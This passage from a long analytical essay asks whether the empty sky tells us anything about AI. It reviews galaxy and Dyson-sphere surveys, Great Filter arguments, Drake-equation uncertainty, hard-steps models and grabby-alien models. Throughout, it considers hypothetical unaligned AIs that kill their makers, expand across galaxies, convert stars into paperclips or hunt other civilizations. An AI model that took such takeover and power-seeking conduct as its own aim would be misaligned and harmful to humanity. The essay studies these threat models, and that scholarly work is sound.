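About 84% of the galaxies studied by Huang and colleagues lie within 0.4 billion light-years. If X is 6 billion light-years, only 3% of the visible civilizations would have altered galaxies that close if they expanded at half the speed of light, and 6% if they expanded at 90% of light speed. The Ĝ search of 2015 probably had a similar ceiling on the share it could detect, since 100,000 galaxies at Ord's average density would fill a sphere only 0.3 billion light-years in radius. The 129 galaxies in the newest Ĝ search are nearby too, so its better sensitivity doesn't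 help it detect civilizations farther away. For Lacki's search, with the same X and D at 2.3 billion light-years, the ceilings are 24% at half the speed of light and 36% at 90%, but only for an AI that enclosed its galaxies completely and kept the screens very cold.

These ceilings also show why a limit such as one galaxy in 6,200 can mislead. That limit treats each galaxy as a separate test, which is reasonable for civilizations that stay in their own galaxies. But an expanding AI would take over whole regions. We already know that nobody has visibly altered the Milky Way, so its neighbours are probably unaltered too, and surveying thousands of them may teach us little more than surveying a few.

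Surveys of the nearby universe show that a conspicuous front is unlikely to arrive soon. If we see a front at a distance of d light-years, approaching at a fraction v of the speed of light, by now it has moved to d(1 − v) light-years away and will reach us in another d(1 − v)/v years. A front seen just beyond 400 million light-years would take another 400 million years to arrive at half the speed of light, or 44 million years at 90% of it.

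A better search would look much farther away. Olson calculates that nearly all visible regions should lie within about 8 billion light-years, because few planets were old enough when light from beyond that distance set out. He suggests many narrow, deep surveys spread over the sky. Using the rate of origins that best fits the date of humanity's arrival, he finds that the nearest region would typically cover 2.7% of the sky if it expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and 0.22% at half the speed of light. For a 95% chance of including the region, astronomers would need about 110 randomly placed images in the first case and about 1,400 in the second. They would still have to recognize altered galaxies at that distance, and the most sensitive method so far relies on detailed data from nearby galaxies.

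### Candidates in the Milky Way

Project Hephaistos looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024, Suazo and colleagues searched about 5 million stars and picked out seven red dwarfs (small, dim stars), all within about 1,000 light-years of Earth. Each seemed to give off more infrared than expected, as if a partial Dyson sphere were capturing roughly 7 to 17% of its light.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these seven stars and three similar ones, labelled A to J. Young stars often have dusty disks that glow in the infrared, but the candidates had normal masses and sizes for mature red dwarfs, and the available spectra showed no clear signs of youth. These findings made ordinary disks a less likely explanation, but didn't make swarms much more likely, because the extra infrared light might not come from the stars.

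For two of the candidates, D and E, the extra infrared light does not come from the star. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed both with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE blurs the relevant infrared light over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had recorded each star and its neighboring galaxy as one object. Other candidates probably have similar explanations. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) examines a radio source associated with candidate G. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that we can detect, so Zackrisson and colleagues take such sources as strong evidence of a background galaxy.

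*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports significant contamination for candidates B and C, weaker evidence of it for several others, and no obvious sign of it for D and I. But the Webb images show a galaxy beside D, so the lack of a visible contaminant near I in older images is poor evidence for a Dyson swarm there.

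Project Hephaistos can provide little evidence about AIs that fill galaxies. Even slow probes could settle the Milky Way in a small fraction of its age, so we would be very lucky to observe an AI while it had reached only a few stars. The project is better suited to finding an AI that took the energy of one star and stopped, such as one guarding its own reward signal.

### Quiet machines

An AI might spread without using much energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once a civilization has AI-run industry in space, it will probably send small probes to other stars as backups, archives and observatories. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, as much as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre near the Earth in about nine hours. It would cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years.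 If each probe built only two or three more, a million to a billion sites could exist within a few million years, most of them dormant and none using much of its star's light.

Ivliev's reason for expansion is that backups are worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of a local catastrophe in a billion years, V is the value of what it would destroy, and c is the share of the energy budget spent on backups. This supports making some backups, but each additional one removes less risk. So a civilization that wanted only safety, like the AI that guards one paperclip, might stop after a few dozen.

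None of the galaxy surveys could detect such probes. However, Ivliev accepts that if an old civilization had spread quietly, it should have left something in or near the solar system, so the lack of any known artefact is evidence against such expansion. That evidence is fairly weak, because a small, inactive machine on an asteroid would be easy to miss and few people have looked. In any case, an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not expand quietly, because quiet expansion is spread without tiling and leaves nearly all matter untouched.

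A galaxy that an AI had finished turning into paperclips could also be hard to find. Paperclips use no energy, so once every star had been converted, the galaxy might give off no starlight or waste heat. A survey that starts from a catalogue of visible galaxies would miss it. Astronomers might instead notice a region with sharp borders and almost no visible galaxies, perhaps with a bright rim where the AI was still converting stars.

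### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations may already be widespread but dormant, waiting for the universe to cool so that they can do more computing with the same energy. The researchers called this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals.

Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument for waiting assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by releasing heat into the cosmic background. They argued that today's universe contains many other things that could absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased, and that waiting does not improve this rate. If they are right, a civilization has no special reason to postpone its computing. Ivliev notes that critics also object to the opportunities lost by waiting.

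Stars are a further difficulty for the proposal, because they radiate energy that a waiting civilization would want later. Such a civilization would have a reason to put them out or store their light, so a galaxy whose stars shine normally is unlikely to belong to one that is carefully saving energy. The proposal also applies only to goals that need computing, since an AI that wants paperclips would value one made today as much as one made in a trillion years, or more if it cares how long each one lasts.

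### Would a first detection be typical?

In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) argues that the first civilization we detect will probably be unusually loud, and perhaps unstable or near its end. Astronomers often find extreme cases first. The first confirmed planets beyond the solar system orbit a pulsar, the dense remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 confirmed by December 2025 do.

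His model compares civilizations in a loud phase with quiet ones. A source four times as bright can be seen from twice as far away, and therefore within eight times the volume. The ratio of loud to quiet detections is therefore about η(L₊/L₋)^(3/2), where η is the share of civilizations' total time spent in the loud phase, and L₊ and L₋ are the loud and quiet brightness. If η is one in a million, most detections are of loud civilizations once these are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones. A civilization that was loud for four days in 10,000 years could reach that brightness by releasing 1% of its lifetime energy during those four days.

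An expanding AI would be conspicuous for billions of years rather than days. Suppose one civilization in a million uses the light of a whole galaxy, and the rest use the light of one star, which is 100 billion times less. By Kipping's formula, we would detect about 30 billion galaxy-users for every civilization using a single star. The real ratio would be much lower, because the formula ignores the time light needs to reach us, but detections would still clearly be biased toward civilizations that use more light. If astronomers found an engineered galaxy, it would show that at least one civilization had expanded, but it would be poor evidence that most civilizations, or most AIs, do the same.

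## Whether an empty sky counts against AI as a common fate

Astronomers have found no engineered galaxies, and writers have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from this. Some infer that AI destroys most civilizations before they can spread through space. Others infer that AI is unlikely to destroy us, because an AI that destroyed its makers would then have spread, and we would have seen it. Both conclusions go further than the evidence allows. An AI that spreads can't explain why we see no sign of anything spreading. But the sky would look the same if no other civilization had ever existed to build an AI.

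### Why an expanding AI can't be the Great Filter

The Great Filter is the obstacle between dead matter and a civilization that visibly spreads. An AI that killed its makers and took over their galaxy could not be part of it, unlike a nuclear war that left nothing we could see from another galaxy, because the AI's galaxy would look at least as strange as one the makers had taken over themselves. Hanson made this point in passing in a blog post about what might lie ahead of us: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

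*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), turns his remark into an argument. Suppose many civilizations reached about our level of technology before spreading through space, and most of them built an AI that destroyed them and expanded. Then we should see some of these AIs in the sky, or one should have reached Earth and prevented us from existing. Neither has happened, so this can't have been the usual fate of a large number of civilizations. The post credits Katja Grace with an earlier and fuller treatment, which also drew on how we should reason from our own existence.

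The argument assumes that an AI's effects would last long enough for us to see them. Hanson's 1998 essay *The Great Filter* gives a reason to expect this. Once a wave of colonization is too large for a single disaster such as a supernova to destroy, only another such wave should be able to stop it, because other colonies would soon resettle any that failed.

The claim that an AI would have prevented our existence needs more care, because we could not have observed a world in which we never existed. A commenter under the post replies that if expanding AIs were common, they would have taken most planets early on, so few civilizations would have arisen as late as ours and still seen an empty sky. People dispute how much weight this argument deserves. The absence of visible AIs is simpler evidence, because we could see an AI that was still too far away to have reached us.

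The post also points out that belief in a late filter, a part of the Great Filter that lies ahead of human-stage civilizations, conflicts with the belief that an expanding AI is the main danger. Hanson (2010) notes in *Beware future filters* that we can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and that none has produced a visible interstellar civilization. By his figures, if a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, a civilization at our stage has less than a 1% chance of spreading visibly. That 1% covers every way of spreading, so fewer than 1% of civilizations like ours could build an AI that destroys them and then visibly spreads. If the whole filter is behind us, this limit doesn't apply, and AI might destroy nearly every civilization that reaches our stage.

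### Papers that make AI the filter

One commenter under the post knew of no one who had argued that AI explains the silence, and doubted that anyone would. At least two papers have since argued this, and both arguments work only if there is some reason we don't see the AIs themselves.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends nearly all technological civilizations within 100 to 200 years. He expects rival groups to turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent, and thinks its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. If superintelligence comes first, it might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them with an engineered virus. Colonies on other planets might survive, but he thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining colony may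 take many decades or centuries.

Garrett then uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect by radio at any one time. It multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a civilization. With optimistic fractions, one civilization arises every 100 years. If civilizations last 100 to 200 years on average, only one or two exist at once, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

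But much longer lifetimes would explain it too. If civilizations lasted a million years, the same formula would give 10,000 of them, or about one for every 30 million stars in the Galaxy. A survey of 1,000 stars would have only a 1 in 30,000 chance of including one, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether civilizations last 200 years or a million.

Garrett's rate is a bigger problem when applied to the past. One civilization every 100 years comes to 50 million over the last 5 billion years. If each had just a one in 70 million chance of leaving behind an AI that settled the Galaxy, the chance that at least one had done so would be even. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy, so his argument works only if the AIs perish with their makers. A nuclear war might destroy both, but a virus would leave the AI unharmed.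 Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same difficulty. The limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations, but any machines that replaced them should show up in our searches.

Ivliev describes a different proposal, which Sergey Popov made in 2026. Civilizations may come to leave their largest decisions to AI, and a rational AI may see no point in expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. This would be a Great Filter without a catastrophe, since the AIs' makers need not die. But the proposal requires nearly every AI to reach the same conclusion, and an AI that wanted resources or safety would have other motives to expand.

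In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) arrives at AI largely by elimination. He doubts that the origin of life is the filter, because he thinks we should assume that Earth is typical of rocky planets. He thinks climate change is too slow, and that nuclear weapons are unlikely to be the filter, since we have survived them so far and few countries can build them. That leaves technologies that are harder to control, and he thinks AI is a good candidate among these.

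The first step is weak because it ignores an observer selection effect. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are. Bailey allows for this kind of effect when he discusses records of past asteroid impacts, and he should apply it to the origin of life too.

Bailey suggests that some civilization's AI may be moving through the cosmos and killing any biological competitors who reveal themselves. Such an AI would have to spread widely without visibly using the stars, and leave planets alone until someone on them attracted its attention. Our survival so far is weak evidence against this, because Earth has sent out radio signals for only about a century, and an AI over 50 light-years away could not have detected them and reached us yet. But Bailey expects AIs to be hostile because instrumental convergence implies that they would seek resources,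 and an AI seeking resources would take planets without waiting for a radio signal.

Fear of one another might be a better reason for AIs to keep quiet. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagines 100 players in separate rooms. One is stronger than the rest, but nobody knows which. Each player can hide or expand. If the strong player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

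When the other 99 hide, a player who expands has a 1 in 100 chance of winning the large prize. A player who values prizes in proportion to their size should hide only if the large prize is less than 100 times the small one. A galaxy has about 100 billion times as many stars as the solar system, so a paperclip maximizer would expand. An AI with strongly diminishing returns might hide, but the silence would last only if the strongest AI also had strongly diminishing returns.

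### What silence puts a limit on

Let N be the expected number of civilizations that have built advanced AI at a place and time where we could see the results. Let f be the chance that such a civilization leads to visible expansion, whether by an AI or by its makers. If civilizations arise and expand independently, the chance that we see no expansion is exp(−Nf).

If N is 1,000 and f is 1%, this chance is about 0.00005, so an empty sky would be very strong evidence that one of the two numbers was wrong. If N is 1 and f is 90%, the chance is about 0.41, and an empty sky would be unsurprising even though expansion is the normal outcome. An empty sky therefore limits the product of N and f, but not f alone.

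N must also exclude any expansion that our surveys would have missed. If fast expansion fronts and faint galaxies mean that we would notice only 3% of 1,000 cases, N falls to 30. With an f of 1%, the chance of seeing no expansion is then 74%.

We can work out how much silence should change our view of f. Suppose, for simplicity, that f is either 50% or zero, which we initially think equally likely, and that N is either 1,000 or zero. If N is 1,000 and f is 50%, silence is practically impossible. In every other case it is certain. The table shows what we should believe after seeing an empty sky.

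| Chance of a crowded universe before we look | Chance of a crowded universe after silence | Chance that f is 50% after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% |

Someone who was nearly sure that other civilizations existed should conclude from an empty sky that they hardly ever expand. But if they doubted it from the start, they learn very little about f, because a universe without other civilizations would be silent whatever the value of f. Much of the disagreement about what an empty sky implies about AI therefore comes from disagreement about how common civilizations are.

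### Why there may be nobody else

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that we should never have been confident that other civilizations existed. Most people who use the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor, which treats the guesses as certain even though some could be wrong by many powers of ten.

A toy example shows how using average values can make an empty galaxy seem far too unlikely. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for every factor, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of it having none is less than 10⁻⁴³. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average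 number of civilizations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of that average.

Sandberg and colleagues apply this to the real equation in two ways. First, they randomly recombine the values other researchers have published for each factor. Second, they use their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. How often life begins is by far the most uncertain. Their middle estimate is generous, at one origin of life per habitable planet, but the standard deviation is 50 powers of ten. The mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million, while the median is 0.32.

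They then ask how different kinds of silence should change these results. In the table, "alone" means the expected number of other civilizations is so low that we are probably the only one.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published values, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges, before looking at the sky | 52% | 38% |
| After finding nobody among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
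| After finding nobody within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| After finding no galaxy-wide civilization in the Ĝ search | 66% | 54% |
| After finding that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row, which has the highest figures, depends on the assumption that civilizations tend to settle the Galaxy if they can. For someone who thinks most AIs and their makers would stay at home, that row doesn't apply, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy remains close to 52%.

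The figures for the observable universe also depend heavily on the spread of 50 powers of ten. With that spread, there is about a 34% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 10²⁰. With the same middle estimate but a spread of 10 powers of ten, the chance would fall to about 2%. Sandberg and colleagues defend a wide spread because nobody knows what chemical steps lead to life, and the time random chemistry needs to produce a working molecule grows exponentially with the molecule's size. This is a good reason for great uncertainty, but it does not show that 50 is the right number.

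Their argument does not need anything so extreme to show that N is very uncertain. Even recombining published values, many of them from people who expected to find other civilizations, leaves a 30% chance that the Galaxy contains no civilization but ours.

Sandberg and colleagues also work out which estimates the silence should lower most. Updating on it lowers their median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which kind of silence they use. Their median estimate of a civilization's lifetime falls by a factor of about two at most. The share of planets with life can fall further because it could already have been extremely small, whereas the range for lifetimes was narrower. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

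Sandberg and colleagues say this conclusion would change if we learned enough about the past steps to reduce our uncertainty to less than seven powers of ten, or if we were radically uncertain about the share of civilizations that become detectable, which they put between 1% and 100%. The second condition matters for AI because anyone who thinks AI might stop all but one civilization in a billion from becoming visible would need a much wider range, and silence would then increase their belief in such a trap. Sandberg and colleagues reply that the trap would have to be extremely reliable, since destroying 99% of civilizations would do little to explain an empty sky. That is a fair reason to consider a near-universal trap unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out.

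### Silence as reassurance

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a recent LessWrong post, takes the empty sky as good news about AI. It argues that if an AI could take over here, the same has probably happened in countless other places, and we should see stars that suddenly brighten, dim or disappear. We see none, so unless we are unique, something must stop the growth of civilizations before they use about 10⁵ to 10⁷ times as much energy as humanity does now. The post concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual AI catastrophe, but that there are many reasons to worry about the Great Filter.

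A commenter objects that the post uses the silence selectively. We see no AIs that destroyed their makers, but we also see no civilizations that survived AI and spread. If the missing AIs showed that AI was safe, the missing civilizations would show equally well that nobody survives it. The simplest explanation of both is that there was nobody there, in which case N is close to zero and we should expect silence however dangerous AI is. The earlier LessWrong post also allowed that a planet might have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life had only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

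A limit on growth would not protect us even if it existed. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about 10,000 times the power that humanity uses. An AI could take all of it, leaving none for crops, before it came near the limit that the post proposes. Another commenter similarly argues that people would still rather control whatever future the Earth has than lose it to an AI that later hits a barrier.

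Silence is reassuring only if the universe has many civilizations and unaligned AIs usually spread. Suppose there were 1,000 civilizations whose fate we could see. For silence to have at least an even chance, f, the fraction of civilizations that produce a visibly spreading AI, would have to be below 0.07%. If half of all unaligned AIs that took over went on to spread visibly, takeovers could have happened in at most 0.14% of civilizations. But if only one in 1,000 of those AIs spread, takeovers could have happened in nearly 70% of civilizations without our noticing. So the stronger the case that these AIs would spread, the more silence in a universe with many civilizations counts against AI takeover being common.

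The limit of 0.07% also covers civilizations that kept control of their AI and spread through space themselves, so in a crowded universe almost none do this either. People who felt safer from AI because of this limit have reason to worry more about whatever stopped the other civilizations from spreading, unless they all chose to stay home.

Evidence about life in our solar system could make the silence more informative. Bailey notes that if we found simple life on Jupiter's moon Europa, the origin of life would be a less likely filter. If that life had begun independently of life on Earth, it would remove much of the uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues rely on, though later steps, such as the evolution of complex cells, might still be very rare. We should then think N was probably larger, and that a civilization like ours is less likely to be destroyed by an AI that goes on to fill the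 sky. A disaster that leaves no trace in the sky would become more likely, including one in which an AI killed its makers and then broke down or stayed at home.

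## Whether humanity is early in the history of the universe

We might be able to see the results of only a few civilizations, either because civilizations are rare at all times or because most have yet to arise. If most are still to come, we should expect to see no signs of expansion even if expansion is the usual outcome. Suppose 1,000 civilizations will eventually arise in the part of space we can see, and each will either expand or build an AI that does. If 99.9% of them arise after today, we should expect to see at most one, and the chance of seeing none is at least 37%.

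The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and its smallest stars can shine for trillions of years. Whether that makes humanity early depends on how a planet's chance of producing a civilization grows with time, and on which planets can produce one at all.

### Why extra time counts for so much

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) noted in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* that two times with unrelated causes are similar by coincidence. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and stars burn slowly because gravity is weak, so one time could easily have been a thousand times the other.

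Carter asked how long intelligent life would take to evolve, on average, if nothing cut evolution short. If it took far less than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about as long, the match between the two times would be an unexplained coincidence. If it took far longer, nearly all planets would run out of time before producing intelligent life, and the few that succeeded would mostly do so late in their star's life, as Earth did. Carter preferred this last answer, which implies that civilizations are extremely rare.

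His model assumes n hard steps, evolutionary transitions that would each take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. If each step happens at a rate λ, the chance that it has happened by time T is 1 − e^(−λT), and the chance that all n have happened is (1 − e^(−λT))ⁿ. For a hard step, λT is small and 1 − e^(−λT) is almost equal to λT, so the chance that all n have happened is about (λT)ⁿ, which grows as Tⁿ. If the steps must come in a fixed order, the chance is smaller but depends on T in the same way.

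Suppose there are six steps, each with an average wait of 5 trillion years. A planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years has a (1/1,000)⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸, chance of completing all six. For one that stays habitable for 50 billion years, the chance is 10⁻¹², a million times higher. The rule holds only while the steps remain hard. If each took 50 billion years on average, nearly every planet that stayed habitable for 10 trillion years would complete all six.

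Medical researchers have used the same mathematics to describe cancer since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous. Almost no cell collects them all, but a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The timing of cancers follows the power law, so it can describe real processes, but this doesn't tell us whether it describes the evolution of intelligence.

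### How many hard steps there were

Carter's model implies that if there are n hard steps, a successful planet should have about 1/n of its time left when the last step is complete. He thought the Earth had about half its time left, and concluded that there were only one or two hard steps. Later models of the Earth's climate gave complex life much less time left, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

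Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from two durations. A habitable period is so short compared with the average wait for a hard step that the step is about equally likely to happen at any moment within it. If n such steps all happened during Earth's habitable period, they divide it into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, as n random points would divide a line. The average gap before a step is the same whether the step usually takes a trillion years or a hundred trillion, given that all the steps happened within the period.

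Hanson and colleagues take the habitable period as 5.4 billion years, so the average gap is 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, and setting the gap equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which gives n = 12.5. That interval may have been anything from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years, so the second estimate could range from 5.7 to 26. They settle on six as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

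These estimates are rough, because each uses a single gap and random gaps vary a lot. With only two hard steps, the Earth would have at least 1.1 billion years left 63% of the time, and life would begin within 0.4 billion years 14% of the time. With six steps, those probabilities are 25% and 37%, so neither duration rules out two steps. The estimate of 12.5 also depends on the origin of life being a hard step. If life begins easily, we can't use its early start to estimate how many hard steps came later.

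### Small stars with long futures

Hanson and colleagues combine the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. They find that if nothing stops later civilizations from arising, more than 99% of advanced life appears after today. The exception is when there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

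The detailed results are less extreme than this headline if planets don't stay habitable for long. If advanced life requires six steps and no planet is habitable for more than 10 billion years, as much as 10.6% of advanced life could have appeared by now. Being in the first tenth would be mildly surprising, but would hardly need a special explanation.

The puzzle is therefore serious only if small, long-lived stars have habitable planets. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, found that their result also depends on this condition, though they didn't use the hard-steps power law. They calculated how the chance of life in a fixed comoving volume changes from the first stars to the distant future. Unless something makes planets of small stars less habitable, life is most likely to exist ten trillion years from now, near stars with about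 a tenth of the Sun's mass. *On the Habitability of Our Universe* (2016) explains that such a calculation only compares eras. The result therefore doesn't depend on how often life begins on a habitable planet, which nobody knows.

If civilizations arise through hard steps, they are far more likely to appear around long-lived stars. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable a thousand times as long has 10¹⁸ times the chance of producing a civilization, provided each step remains unlikely even over the longer time. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that if the hard-steps model is right, we were very unlikely to orbit a yellow star, unless tidally locked planets, which always turn the same side to their star, are uninhabitable. Small, long-lived stars are dim, so a planet must orbit close to one to stay warm, and at that distance tides tend to lock it.

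Planets of small stars may also suffer from stellar flares, a runaway greenhouse effect, too little ultraviolet light early on, and the loss of their atmospheres and plate tectonics. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems are decisive only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. A large fraction of planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of the problems matter less. This is a fair point about life but a weaker one about civilizations, because a species that lives under water can't light a fire and may never smelt metal or build a computer.

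Hanson and colleagues also find that the puzzle remains even if small stars are much less suitable for life, because the longest-lived planets have such an advantage. The puzzle would go away only if small stars were almost entirely barren. Loeb and colleagues expect astronomers to settle the matter by looking for signs of life in the atmospheres of Earth-mass planets that pass in front of small stars.

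### A deadline set by expansion

Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", will fill most of space within a few billion years and prevent new ones from arising there. Any civilization that finds itself in empty space must therefore have arisen before the expansion reached it. Small stars will last for trillions of years more, but that doesn't make our early date surprising, because no civilization like ours would arise that late.

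A grabby civilization in this model spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and never disappears unless another displaces it. To simulate a history, Hanson and colleagues scatter possible starting points at random through space and give each a date drawn from the power law, which makes later dates more common. They then delete every starting point that an earlier civilization would already have reached, and the remaining points are the civilizations of that simulated universe.

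Three numbers determine the model's outcome. One of them, the power, sets how steeply the rate at which civilizations appear rises with time. Hanson and colleagues base it on the number of hard steps and use six, although the power tends to be somewhat higher for a whole galaxy than for a single planet.

The timescale determines how soon grabby civilizations start to appear often. To estimate it, they assume that our date is a typical one for the birth of such a civilization. Our date can inform the estimate even if we never become one. They compare us to someone on a strange planet who feels able to jump 1.3 metres, when she can jump only half a metre on Earth. She can infer that gravity there is about as weak as on Mars, even if she never jumps.

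Hanson and colleagues infer from the lack of visible alien civilizations that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. In their model, when a typical grabby civilization is born, others already hold a third to a half of space. If those civilizations spread slowly, we should see their territories, most of which would look far wider than the Moon. We would see few of them if they spread fast, as Olson and Ord showed with their formulas.

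This last estimate assumes that we would have noticed altered territories, but existing surveys could have caught only a small share of the less conspicuous ones. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that if the changes are subtle, civilizations could be expanding more slowly, and they say astronomers should look for long circular borders in the sky.

### What the model predicts

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimate that we or our successors could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives the range for the middle half of civilizations in two of their scenarios.

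| | Half of light speed, power of 6 | Three quarters of light speed, power of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe when a civilization starts | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time until it could meet another | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Share of space already taken | 17 to 68% | 19 to 71% |

The fit favours higher speeds because, in the slower scenario, at least three quarters of new civilizations can already see another civilization's territory, so it would be unusual that we see none.

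The estimate that 40 to 50% of space is already taken comes mostly from assuming that the date humanity arose is typical of grabby civilizations. Few civilizations arise before space starts to fill, and few find room once it is mostly full, so a typical one arises when space is partly full. Changing the expansion speed or the timescale stretches the simulated history without changing this share. If we are unusually early even among grabby civilizations, much less of space is taken.

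The model also implies that we should expect other quiet civilizations, meaning ones that don't expand, in the Milky Way only if they greatly outnumber grabby ones. Suppose a grabby civilization ends up with 10 million average galaxies. The Milky Way has about a thousand times as many stars as an average galaxy, so there is one grabby civilization for every 10,000 galaxies like ours. To expect one other quiet civilization in the Milky Way's whole history, we would need about 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one. Hanson and colleagues calculate that for one to be active there now, fewer than one civilization in 10 million could go on to expand, even if quiet civilizations last a million years.

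If human-stage civilizations usually build an AI that spreads, this model implies that we have no neighbours in the Galaxy and never had any. Finding one would give us reason to think that very few civilizations, or their AIs, ever expand.

### Whether the steps were hard

The strongest challenge to the hard-steps model comes from Earth's history. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which could mean it was improbable, but there are other reasons we might find only one example.

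Other examples may have died out without a trace. All land plants, more than 500,000 species, inherited their photosynthetic organelles from a single ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium. A very similar merger occurred about 100 million years ago in an amoeba called *Paulinella*, but until biologists recognized this, they had long treated the older merger as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

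The first success may also prevent a second. Established organisms can outcompete newcomers before the newcomers have time to improve. Organisms can even destroy the conditions they arose in. For example, the chemistry that produced the first cells probably needed air without oxygen, and life later added oxygen to the air.

Mills and colleagues then propose that a lack of oxygen delayed our arrival. People need more than half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history. Fire needs even more. Carter thought that evolution is usually slow because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why our arrival should have been delayed. If a lack of oxygen explains the delay, evolution needed no great luck to produce us.

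The timing of the five candidate steps doesn't settle whether the hard-steps model is right. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and Mills and colleagues grant that such regular spacing seems to fit the model. But the spacing is a little more regular than the model predicts. Five randomly timed steps should leave gaps that vary by about 0.7 billion years, while the observed variation is 0.2 to 0.4 billion. With so few gaps, this difference could easily be chance.

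Mills and colleagues' account still contains a coincidence, because oxygen might have built up in 400 million years rather than 4 billion. They answer that Earth may have been slow and other planets faster. But if no step is hard and many planets are faster than ours, civilizations billions of years older than ours should be common, and the absence of any sign of them would be strong evidence that neither they nor their AIs usually expand.

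They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, it would be a hard step in geology rather than biology. The atmospheres of other planets could help test which steps are hard. If the origin of life is hard, few Earth-like planets should show signs of life. If life begins easily but photosynthesis is hard, many should have life but few should have oxygen.

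However, finding that life is common would not by itself be evidence against our being early. In a Centauri Dreams review of Hanson and colleagues' paper, Dave Moore (2022) argues that if we arrived improbably early, many other worlds should have life that has completed only some of the steps. That follows if the first steps are among the easier ones. Finding many planets with oxygen-rich air would be better evidence for Mills and colleagues' view, since it would show that several of the supposed hard steps are not hard.

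### Whether our date is typical

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter treats us as a random sample of comparable observers at other places and times. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Hanson and colleagues use it both to argue that we are early and to set the timescale of their model.

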